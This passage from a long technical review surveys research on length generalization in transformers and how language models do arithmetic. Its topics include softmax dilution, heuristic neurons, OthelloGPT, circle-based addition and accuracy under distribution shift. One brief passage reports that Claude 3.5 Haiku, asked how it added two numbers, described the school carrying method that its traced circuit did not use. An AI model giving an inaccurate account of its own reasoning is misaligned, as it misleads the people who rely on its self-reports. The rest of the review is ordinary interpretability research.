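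More generally, let *f* be the true rule and *g* the trained network, and suppose they agree on all inputs of up to N tokens. Take any longer input *x*. If there is an input *z* of at most N tokens such that f(x) ≈ f(z) and g(x) ≈ g(z), then the agreement on *z* carries over to *x*. Izzo and colleagues prove that such a *z* exists for one-layer transformers if N is at least of the order of

max { 2^(p/γ), L²·Δ⁷·|Σ|⁶·τ² / ε² }

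In this formula, *p* is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the attention scores that the network can produce. *L* measures the size of the weights, Δ is the length of the repeating pattern of positions, |Σ| is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back the network can attend by position, and ε is the permitted error.

These lengths are certain to suffice, but they are far too large to use as practical advice. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and over 4 billion for a gap of 0.5. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes |Σ|⁶ alone about 10²⁸. The formula is more useful for showing what makes a task need longer training inputs, such as a longer repeating pattern, more kinds of token or a smaller allowed error.

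The experiments support these trends. Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the task with three tokens and on averaging every *p*-th token, and two-layer transformers on a generalized version of the induction-head task. In each case the test error levelled off as inputs became longer. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer inputs, and at a higher value for more complex versions of the task. For simple tasks like these, an evaluator who sees the error level off at moderate lengths has some reason to expect it to stay there. But this assumes that long inputs have a similar mix of tokens to short ones. If inputs above some length use tokens that never occur in shorter ones, no bound of this kind can exist.

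Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how the necessary training length depends on the complexity of the true rule. Their learner has unlimited computing power, sees every string up to some length with its correct label, and picks the simplest rule that fits them all. If the true rule is a finite automaton with *c* states (a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string), strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough. For 10 states, that means all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols.

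For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, no formula can give a sufficient length. Such a formula would let a program decide whether any two grammars describe the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this in general. A sufficient length exists for each grammar, but nobody can calculate it from the grammar's size. For one-layer C-RASP functions, Chen and colleagues prove that a length of order T² is enough, where *T* is the precision of the function's numbers. For two layers, the exponent grows with the number of attention heads.

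The parity task shows that generalizing to longer inputs depends heavily on which rules are simple for the learner. Parity needs an automaton with just two states, one for even and one for odd, so a learner biased toward small automata can identify it from strings of at most two symbols. Transformers trained on parity strings many times longer than that still fail on strings longer than those in training. The complexity of the true rule therefore predicts very little about generalization unless we measure it in a way that suits the network.

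### How a correct procedure breaks down

A network can learn the right procedure and still fail on longer inputs, for example because it never used the later positions in training. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel, so it needs each token's position as additional values. In many of these experiments, every position has its own learned values. If no training input exceeds 50 tokens, the values for position 51 stay at their random starting point, as do the values for a number token that never occurs in training.

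Zhou and colleagues avoided this by placing several short examples one after another and shifting them along the network's input, so that every position received training. That solves the problem for single positions, but not necessarily for pairs. Positions 3 and 120, for example, may never belong to the same example, and a chance match between their values could draw attention from one to the other on a long input. The complexity score in Huang and colleagues' theorem penalizes such matches. Ordinary training doesn't penalize them, although the usual starting weights tend to keep them small in wide networks.

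Another cause is the formula that attention heads use. A head gives each item a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

weight of item i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Suppose an attention head scores the one relevant item 5 above all the others. Since e⁵ is about 148, that item's softmax weight among 100 items is 148 / (148 + 99), or about 60 per cent. Among 1,000 items it is 148 / (148 + 999), or about 13 per cent, and among 10,000 it is about 1.5 per cent. In the two longer cases, the head still ranks the relevant item first, but most of its output comes from the others. If a later layer responds only when the relevant item has more than half the weight, the procedure works for up to 149 items and fails on longer inputs.

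*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that softmax attention spreads out as the number of items, *n*, grows. The paper reports that attention heads which focus sharply on familiar inputs do not do so reliably on larger ones, even for a task as simple as finding the smallest item. In general, attention can stay sharp only if the gap between the highest score and the others grows with *n*. If the highest score exceeds the lowest by at most δ, no item can have an attention weight above e^δ/n, a bound that *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) uses in its analysis. A network with parameters of limited size can produce only a limited gap, so the bound falls towards zero as *n* grows.

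Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length would prevent this. When the input grows from 100 to 1,000 items, the logarithm grows by half, so a lead of 5 becomes 7.5, and the item's weight is about 64 per cent instead of 13. Huang and colleagues build this scaling into their theoretical transformers. Izzo and colleagues apply it only to nearby tokens. Without it, the influence of those tokens would always fade to nothing on long inputs, and the network could not work as an induction head. Standard transformers lack the scaling, so a guarantee from these theories may not apply to them.

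Engineers have also changed networks so that they can do more steps on longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers repeatedly and adjusts the number of repetitions to the problem, much as DT-Net did on larger mazes. This improved results on tasks without a known RASP-L program, including parity and addition.

A heuristic ensemble would be expected to lose accuracy on longer inputs, but untrained positions or diluted attention can cause the same drop in a network with a general algorithm. This makes it harder to infer a network's mechanism from its accuracy. Researchers can at least measure the cause of dilution. They can use the attention scores to estimate the input length at which the right item will no longer receive most of the attention.

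### What the network can see while it works

A longer problem often requires more intermediate steps, which a language model usually writes into its own input as it goes. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a recursive model, which opens a new, empty context for each subproblem and returns only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, the recursive model doubles 2 in one context and returns 4. It then squares 4 in another context, keeps the 6 from 16, and adds 1 to get 7. A chain-of-thought model takes the same steps but can see everything written so far.

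Both models were six-layer transformers that learned from the same computations. The researchers limited the training examples to computations of at most 595 tokens, counting every written step, and tested the models on longer ones.

| Length of computation, relative to 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
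| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, the chain-of-thought model soon did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive one with only a constant number of extra layers, so it could have represented the right rule, but training found a different one. The chain-of-thought model can fit its training data with any pattern in the whole text, while the recursive model can use only the current subproblem. The recursive model did worse on the longest computations because some of the subproblems were longer than those in training.

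To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned instead, the researchers planted clues to the answer in its training data. In one training set, a value returned deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. The chain-of-thought model scored 100 per cent on new examples where the two still matched. When the researchers made them differ, it was right only 7.0 per cent of the time and gave the planted value in 92.7 per cent of cases. The recursive model, which could not see that value, scored 87.3 per cent. In six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model followed the clue between 69.7 and 99.3 per cent of the time.

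A person who knew the clue could therefore have predicted most of the wrong answers, as with the adder that drops every carry. A person who didn't know it could not have foreseen them from the near-perfect scores in training conditions. Nobody plants the clues in a real training set, so the hard part of predicting errors is finding them. The experiment also uses small networks and artificial arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about how often large language models rely on such patterns.

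### Length learned from another task

The lengths of input a procedure works on can also depend on the other tasks the network learns. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring carries, and marking where carries occur. These networks often learned to add numbers of up to about 32 digits, while networks trained on addition alone failed once the numbers were slightly longer than 16 digits.

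The networks did not learn to add longer numbers when the longer task was only to copy the first number, so seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself. Transfer from the longer task was strongest when the maximum lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two. Cai and colleagues found that it tended to occur when both tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests that the network had learned one procedure and applied it to both. This evidence is preliminary.

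Ordinary text may have a similar effect. The researchers taught reversed addition and a maze task to versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, taken from different stages of its original training. Versions with more of the original training worked on longer inputs in both tasks. The model could not do the addition beforehand, and the maze task used tokens it had never seen, so it had not already learned the answers. The longest example of a task in a language model's training data is therefore an unreliable guide to the length at which the model will start to fail.

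### The same training with a different seed

In the transfer experiments, the five networks in each group received the same data and differed only in their starting weights, yet only some worked on longer inputs. Even within one training run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits kept rising and falling. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some transformers added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but results varied widely across ten runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. A further test combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. The researchers concluded that the starting weights and the data order probably both matter, and that the way the network encodes positions does not explain the differences. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reached 98 per cent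 accuracy on 100-digit sums by having the network write out its steps. This method was less sensitive to the seed than earlier ones, but results on longer sums still varied considerably.

Five or ten runs are too few to tell whether the results spread out evenly or fall into groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used the reversed format with position hints, in which a short program can do addition. At many network sizes the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of counting fully correct answers, so strict marking alone did not cause it.

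The probability that a network ended up in the successful group rose gradually with its size. A researcher who trains only one network at each size may therefore mistake a change in the odds for a sudden leap in ability. Single-layer networks never extended to 40 digits, however wide they were, although they were perfectly accurate on familiar lengths.

The average over all runs can hide improvement in the successful ones. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of network size because fewer runs succeeded as networks grew, even though the successful runs kept improving. If half the networks in a group score 95 per cent and the other half score 5 per cent, none of them scores near the average of 50 per cent.

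Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, though not on a task about length. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of runs hardly ever produced a valid answer and the other consistently did. Runs of a model three times as large did not split at this mixture. Outside arithmetic, seeds also affect how language classifiers behave on unfamiliar sentences.

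A network is more likely to succeed on longer inputs if a short program can solve the task, but an evaluator can't tell from this whether a particular network will succeed. Testing that network on a few dozen 40-digit sums would usually show whether it can add numbers of that length.

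## How does a heuristic ensemble answer, and why does it fail unevenly?

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from data made for it. Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, and they may do it quite differently. Nikankin and colleagues examined four such models without training them further in arithmetic. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. It represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, and the model has to produce 158 in one step. Column subtraction is hard to apply because the model never receives the digits separately.

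When both numbers are between 0 and 300, Llama3-8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications. A correct general algorithm would score 100 per cent on all four.

### Finding the circuit

To find which components help produce the answer, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on one question, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the output of a single component with the output it produces for another question, such as 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 then fell, or the probability of 38 rose, the component affected the answer. They used 100 questions for each of the four operations and kept only questions that the model answers correctly.

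Very few attention heads made a difference. Three of them serve all four operations, and each copies one part of the question (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position, the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the model then turn this information into an answer. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal values succeeded only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

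The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, to see whether the circuit was enough by itself. Let NL be the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" means the model with every component averaged. A useless circuit scores 0, and one that matches the whole model scores 1. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.96 on average, with its lowest value, 0.90, on multiplication.

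This is good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on these questions. But a right answer whose logit falls just short of the highest still scores nearly 1, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of the questions right. The researchers also selected questions that the model gets right, so the score is better evidence of how the model succeeds than of how it fails.

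### From neurons to rules

The circuit needs only about 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, and about 45 per cent of them are specific to that operation.

Many plots of a neuron's activity against the two numbers in the question show simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 fires (becomes strongly active) when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Another fires when the result is a multiple of 8, and another fires when the two numbers are equal and raises the logit of 0. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information for later layers instead of raising the logits of likely answers themselves, because the fact that 226 is even doesn't narrow down the result until the model also has information about 68.

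A program then compared each neuron with a list of rule types: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of results. For a rule that covers 1,000 questions, the program took the 1,000 questions that activated the neuron most strongly and counted a match if the rule covered more than about 600 of them. By this standard, 91 per cent of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

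The figure depends on several choices. The researchers wrote the list of rule types after looking at the plots, and they set the 60 per cent threshold by estimating false and missed matches by hand. A neuron could also match any of a large number of specific ranges and remainders. It matters more for predicting errors that a neuron can match a rule and still respond weakly to many of the questions the rule covers. A label such as "fires when the result ends in 8" therefore describes a tendency with unlisted exceptions.

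### Switching the rules off

If these rules produce the answers, switching one off should lower accuracy more on the questions it covers than on others. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all the matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 questions that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered questions started at 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on the other questions fell less.

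So the model still answered most of the covered questions correctly. According to the researchers, this is partly because a rule's neurons don't respond to every question they should, so some questions depended little on them, and partly because other rules also contribute to each answer.

In their other experiment, they used the two numbers in the question and the right answer to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. They repeated this on Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. Switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. The rules accumulated gradually during training,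 and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, so the removal is unlikely to be damaging the whole model. These results show roughly which questions the neurons matter for, but not whether the neurons are independent rules or parts of one larger procedure.

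### Why counting rules does not predict errors

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B goes wrong where too few rules apply by comparing 50 questions that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average. But on those questions, all the heuristic neurons together raised the logit of the right answer slightly less, on average, than on the questions it got right.

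More rules can produce a smaller total. Three rules that each add 1 point give the right answer 3 points, while five that each add 0.5 give it only 2.5, so it would lose to a wrong answer with 2.6. To forecast the result, an evaluator would need to measure how strongly each rule fires on that question and how much the rules add to the wrong answers. Even then, the forecast might be poor, because the measured difference in averages was slight and came from only 100 questions.

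An invented example shows how the missing rule affects the kind of error. Suppose a model answers 226 − 68 using just three rules, and each adds one point to every number that fits it:

- The result lies between 150 and 180.
- The result ends in 8.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

The right answer, 158, fits all three rules and gets 3 points. Every other number gets 2 or fewer. For example, 168 gets 2 because it is in the range and ends in 8 but is divisible by 3. Now suppose one rule fails to fire on this question.

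| Rule that fails to fire | Numbers that share the highest score |
|---|---|
| None | 158 |
| Remainder when divided by 3 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Range | 158 and all numbers a multiple of 30 away, such as 128 and 188 |
| Last digit | 152, 155, 158 and so on up to 179 |

Without the remainder rule, a wrong answer is too high by 10 or 20. Without the range rule, a wrong answer has the right last digit but may be far too large or too small. Without the last-digit rule, a wrong answer is off by at most 21 but usually ends in the wrong digit. In a real model, small contributions from other neurons would decide between the tied numbers.

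Someone who sees the answer 188 can work out that the range rule probably failed. Predicting the error beforehand is much harder, because it requires knowing which rules will fail on which questions, and each rule in a heuristic ensemble can have its own exceptions. Errors were easier to predict in the one-layer addition network described earlier. It had a single limit on how far it could pass a carry, and anyone who knew that limit could list the sums it would get wrong.

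This is why errors can be uneven among very similar questions. Column subtraction takes the same steps for 226 − 68 and 227 − 69, and both give 158. A neuron that responds when the first number is even contributes only to 226 − 68. If that contribution decides the outcome, a model can get one question right and the other wrong, though a person would find them equally hard.

### OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, raises a similar question about what counts as a rule. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it encloses a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then become the player's. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights. It receives a list of moves, such as C3, C4, D5, and predicts which moves are legal next. It never receives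 a picture of the board, but researchers can read the state of each square from its internal values, and changing those values changes the predicted moves to match the altered board.

Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work from 2024 that found the network does this with many heuristics. The researchers traced one rule in detail. If a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to belong to the opponent. This is a sensible guess about a line of enclosed discs, but it is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may already belong to the other side. Later layers usually correct these mistakes.

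To predict legal moves, the network has to recognize the 1,036 relevant arrangements of discs that permit a move. Neurons in three of the later layers identified 75 per cent of them almost without misses or false alarms, and about 91 per cent by a looser standard. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely available early in the game.

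OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move about one time in 10,000. A short program that implements the rules of Othello would never make this mistake. The researchers suggested that the errors might come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but they had not yet examined the errors.

They described their report as interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm. They had checked one of the circuits on only 50 games. OthelloGPT may also be much larger than the game requires, which would leave room for many memorized rules that a smaller network could not store.

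Other researchers objected that any algorithm could look like a collection of local checks once it runs in parallel. An ordinary program updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it has to perform many checks at once, and using a neuron for each check might be the best way available. The 1,036 arrangements all follow from the one-sentence rule about enclosed lines, so neurons that recognized all of them perfectly would count as a general algorithm by the criterion of a short description, even though each neuron handled only a few cases. The rule about A4 is different because it gives wrong answers and does not follow from the rules of the game. It therefore seems reasonable to call the network's reconstruction of the board a heuristic ensemble, while its recognition of legal moves is closer to a general algorithm.

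### Do language models add on circles?

Researchers disagree similarly about arithmetic, partly over the same models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the four models from the study of heuristics, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third, Llama3.1-8B. They concluded that all three use a version of the circle-based method that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition.

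In their account, the model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with period 10, 47 is at the same point as 7, 17 and 27, so this circle records the last digit. The circle with period 2 records whether a number is odd or even, and the line and the circle with period 100 record its size. As in modular addition, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles.

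To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal values for the first number with an approximation built from nine quantities: one for the line, plus a sine and a cosine for each circle. At the best layer, the approximation raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original values and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

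This account also explains why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by exactly 10. The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, so an answer wrong by 10 falls at the same point as the right answer on three of the four circles. If the circles had equal weight and nothing else contributed, the right answer would score 4, an answer wrong by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer wrong by 1 would score 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high.

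Errors of 10 seem to come from the final step, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers were more often too low than too high. A missed carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but the researchers found that such errors were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

A heuristic ensemble would produce the same errors if its last-digit rules were reliable and its size rules were weaker. In the invented example, losing the remainder rule also made the answer wrong by 10 or 20. The errors therefore suggest that the model handles last digits and size separately, but they don't distinguish between the two theories.

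Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a similar division in 2025, when they traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest such number would have been 85, another error of exactly 10.

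The component that handles last digits 6 and 9 supplies only the last digit of their sum, but it does so in varied settings. For example, it is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, because adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

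When asked how it added the numbers, the model mentioned none of this. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that the tracing method follows the steps of a "replacement model", in which more readable components replace the MLPs they were trained to approximate. The path it finds may therefore differ from what the original model does, but experiments on the original can check for this.

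### One adder for several tasks

More recent evidence suggests that the two descriptions can apply to the same neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting round the circle on which it represents the months.

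The researchers copied the part of the model's internal state that holds the sum in 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February, whatever the question had been. When they instead copied the state from a question about six months after August into an ordinary addition, the model output 14. The same 28 neurons in one layer contribute to sums, months, weekdays and hours. They form separate groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a different period.

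Each of these groups provides only partial information about the sum, like the heuristic neurons of Nikankin and colleagues. But the groups are few, follow a common pattern and serve four tasks, as we would expect from a short general procedure.

The experiment also located the cause of some errors. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues took its internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly and copied it into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. An evaluator who saw only the wrong month could not tell whether the addition or the conversion had failed, and so could not predict whether the model would also get 20 + 10 wrong.

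Another result resembles the invented example with the range rule missing. After the researchers copied the sum 14 from a month question into an addition problem, the model sometimes output 114. The periods they had identified (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds place when it works with months, because month questions never require it.

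Their evidence for the circles is also limited. They had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not determine the answer.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 is a heuristic in one account and responds to a point on the circle with period 10 in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic representations of numbers but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark say their algorithm could be one method among several, and that it fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models. They also could not isolate the step that combines two numbers into their sum.

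The studies also used different questions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and told GPT-J to output only a number, and the model got 80.5 per cent of sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions, and the model got 23 per cent right. GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so an algorithm for two-digit sums might not cover larger numbers. A fair comparison would use the same model, wording and range of numbers.

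The most direct test would be to write each theory as a program and compare its answers with the model's, including the wrong ones, as Knutson and colleagues did for mazes. One program would contain the circles and a few fitted weights. The other would also list every neuron's individual exceptions. If the shorter program predicted new errors about as well as the longer one, the mechanism would count as a general algorithm, though an imprecise one. If the exceptions made the predictions much better, "heuristic ensemble" would be the more accurate name.

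Removing parts of the mechanism could also help show whether a model uses a single circle for last digits or separate rules for different sums. Damage to a single circle should affect the last digits of all kinds of sum, whereas it should be possible to damage some separate rules and leave the rest intact. The gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found in individual rules favour separate rules, while the shared neurons in Feucht and colleagues' study favour a single circle. On the present evidence, a reasonable guess is that these models combine a fairly regular core with a less regular set of additional rules.

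A model's answer may also depend on the format of the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines whether the same neurons compute a sum when it is written in symbols, in words or in computer code. If they don't, a model could pass a thorough test in one format and fail in another.

The mechanism a model uses may also depend on how it reads numbers. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time could use a different mechanism, since the methods people learn at school need separate digits. The small addition networks described earlier learned to work digit by digit. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that they fully verified a transformer of this kind, including the rare cases. But these networks were trained only on arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about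 what a model learns from general text.

### More varied data and the rule behind it

The variety of the training data may help determine whether training leads to partial rules or a general one. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* with a task simple enough to control completely. The network receives one complete example and the first two tokens of another. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the right continuation is "moon", because the example follows the pattern ABB. After "cat dog cat, sun moon", it is "sun", because the pattern is ABA.

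A network can learn the pattern itself, or it can learn which tokens usually play the part of A and which the part of B. To tell these apart, Li and Webb measured the average internal values at the third token of ABA examples and of ABB examples. They then ran the network on an ABA example and changed its values at that token:

new value = old value − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the network uses an abstract representation of the pattern, it should now answer as if the example had been ABB. The flip rate is the share of trials in which it does.

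The flip rate was 98 per cent when the network trained on a set of data in which any token could play either part, and close to zero when it trained on a set in which every token always played the same part. Accuracy on familiar inputs was nearly perfect in both cases. The network could fit the second set without separating the pattern from the tokens.

Other kinds of variety had similar effects. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns to learn, the flip rate was 5 per cent. It rose to 95 per cent with ten patterns, and to nearly 100 per cent with two patterns and a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens instead of 100. More training examples also raised the rate, but that comparison is less informative because the networks with the fewest examples did not generalize even to familiar kinds of input.

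Li and Webb then reversed the tokens' roles from training. Networks trained with a small vocabulary and fixed roles failed, as expected if they relied on each token's usual role. Networks with a larger vocabulary did well even when every token had a fixed role in training. This is a little surprising given how low the flip rate fell with fixed roles, and the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

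The design of the network mattered much less. Three altered transformers, each without a feature that seemed important for handling abstract patterns, still had flip rates between about 90 and 100 per cent. Even networks built only from MLPs, without attention heads, showed the same signs of using the pattern. The experiments used artificial sequences and three training runs per condition, so they don't show how much variety a large language model would need to learn a general rule for something like arithmetic.

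The mechanism also changed during training. Li and Webb took their main measurements when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they trained the small-vocabulary networks long past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. An evaluator who examined such a network when it first reached 95 per cent would have found a mechanism based on individual tokens, but that finding would have been out of date by the end of training.

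## How predictable are failures under distribution shift?

Li and Webb could check what their networks had learned because they had designed the task. Networks in practical use classify photographs, medical scans or ordinary sentences, and nobody has worked out in detail how most of them do it. Researchers instead measure how accuracy changes under distribution shift, a change in the inputs between training and use, such as a move to scans from another hospital.

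Forecasting an average score is different from forecasting a single failure. A hospital may have good reason to expect a network to misread about 10 per cent of its scans without knowing which ones. The average is enough to choose between two networks or to decide whether a doctor should check every scan, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether the network has misread a particular scan.

### Forecasting an average score

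A model's average accuracy under distribution shift can be easy to forecast. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on pairs of test sets, one from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) and one from a different source (out-of-distribution). For many pairs, when they plotted the models' out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models usually did worse on the shifted data, but their in-distribution accuracy predicted almost exactly how much worse.

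One pair was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a later collection that other researchers had built in nearly the same way. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in out-of-distribution scores across 1,060 models, and for 98.4 per cent across 162 models that classified satellite images taken in later years than their training images. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods, such as comparing each image with stored examples, fell on the same line as neural networks.

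An evaluator can therefore test some existing models on both sets, fit a line, and forecast a new model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. The relationship is linear only after the probit conversion, which expresses an accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1 per cent in-distribution accuracy has a forecast out-of-distribution value of 0.7, which converts back to 75.8 per cent. For a model with 97.7 per cent, the forecast is 1.4, or 91.9 per cent.

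To fit the line, the evaluator needs correct answers for some of the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out that without those answers, the line suggests which model is likely to do best but not how well it will do. They found a similar regularity in how often two networks agree, which anyone can measure without the correct answers.

Miller and colleagues also showed how a line could arise in a simple mathematical model. Each input is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds with spread σ around opposite centres. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to a direction θ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. The accuracy before and after the shift then obeys

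probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(angle between θ and Δ)

In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.003, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers fall close to one line with slope α/γ.

This argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. If a classifier relies on a shortcut that the shift breaks, Δ is no longer at right angles to θ. The last term can then be large and can differ between two classifiers with the same in-distribution score. The simple model therefore gives a reason to expect the line to fail when partial rules stop working, which is the case that matters most for heuristic ensembles.

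### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found some exceptions themselves. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a network has to detect breast cancer. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the out-of-distribution test used images from a hospital that did not appear in training. Among networks with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

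Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation. This rose to 93 per cent when the researchers made the noise vary in the same way as the photographs, an improvement their mathematical model had predicted. Earlier training on other images sometimes changed the line too. In a task with photographs from wildlife cameras, networks that had first trained on a large general collection of images followed a different line from those that had not.

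Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant input features, can even reverse the relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted data. They also proved that, for a simple type of classifier, out-of-distribution error must be large under certain conditions on the label noise and the irrelevant features.

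The line's frequent success may also reflect the test sets more than the networks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that the line still holds on most leading collections of shifted data, and argues that these collections lack the kind of shift that would expose a harmful shortcut. For example, if a network recognizes cows partly by the grass around them, testing it on photographs of other cows in other fields will not reveal the problem.

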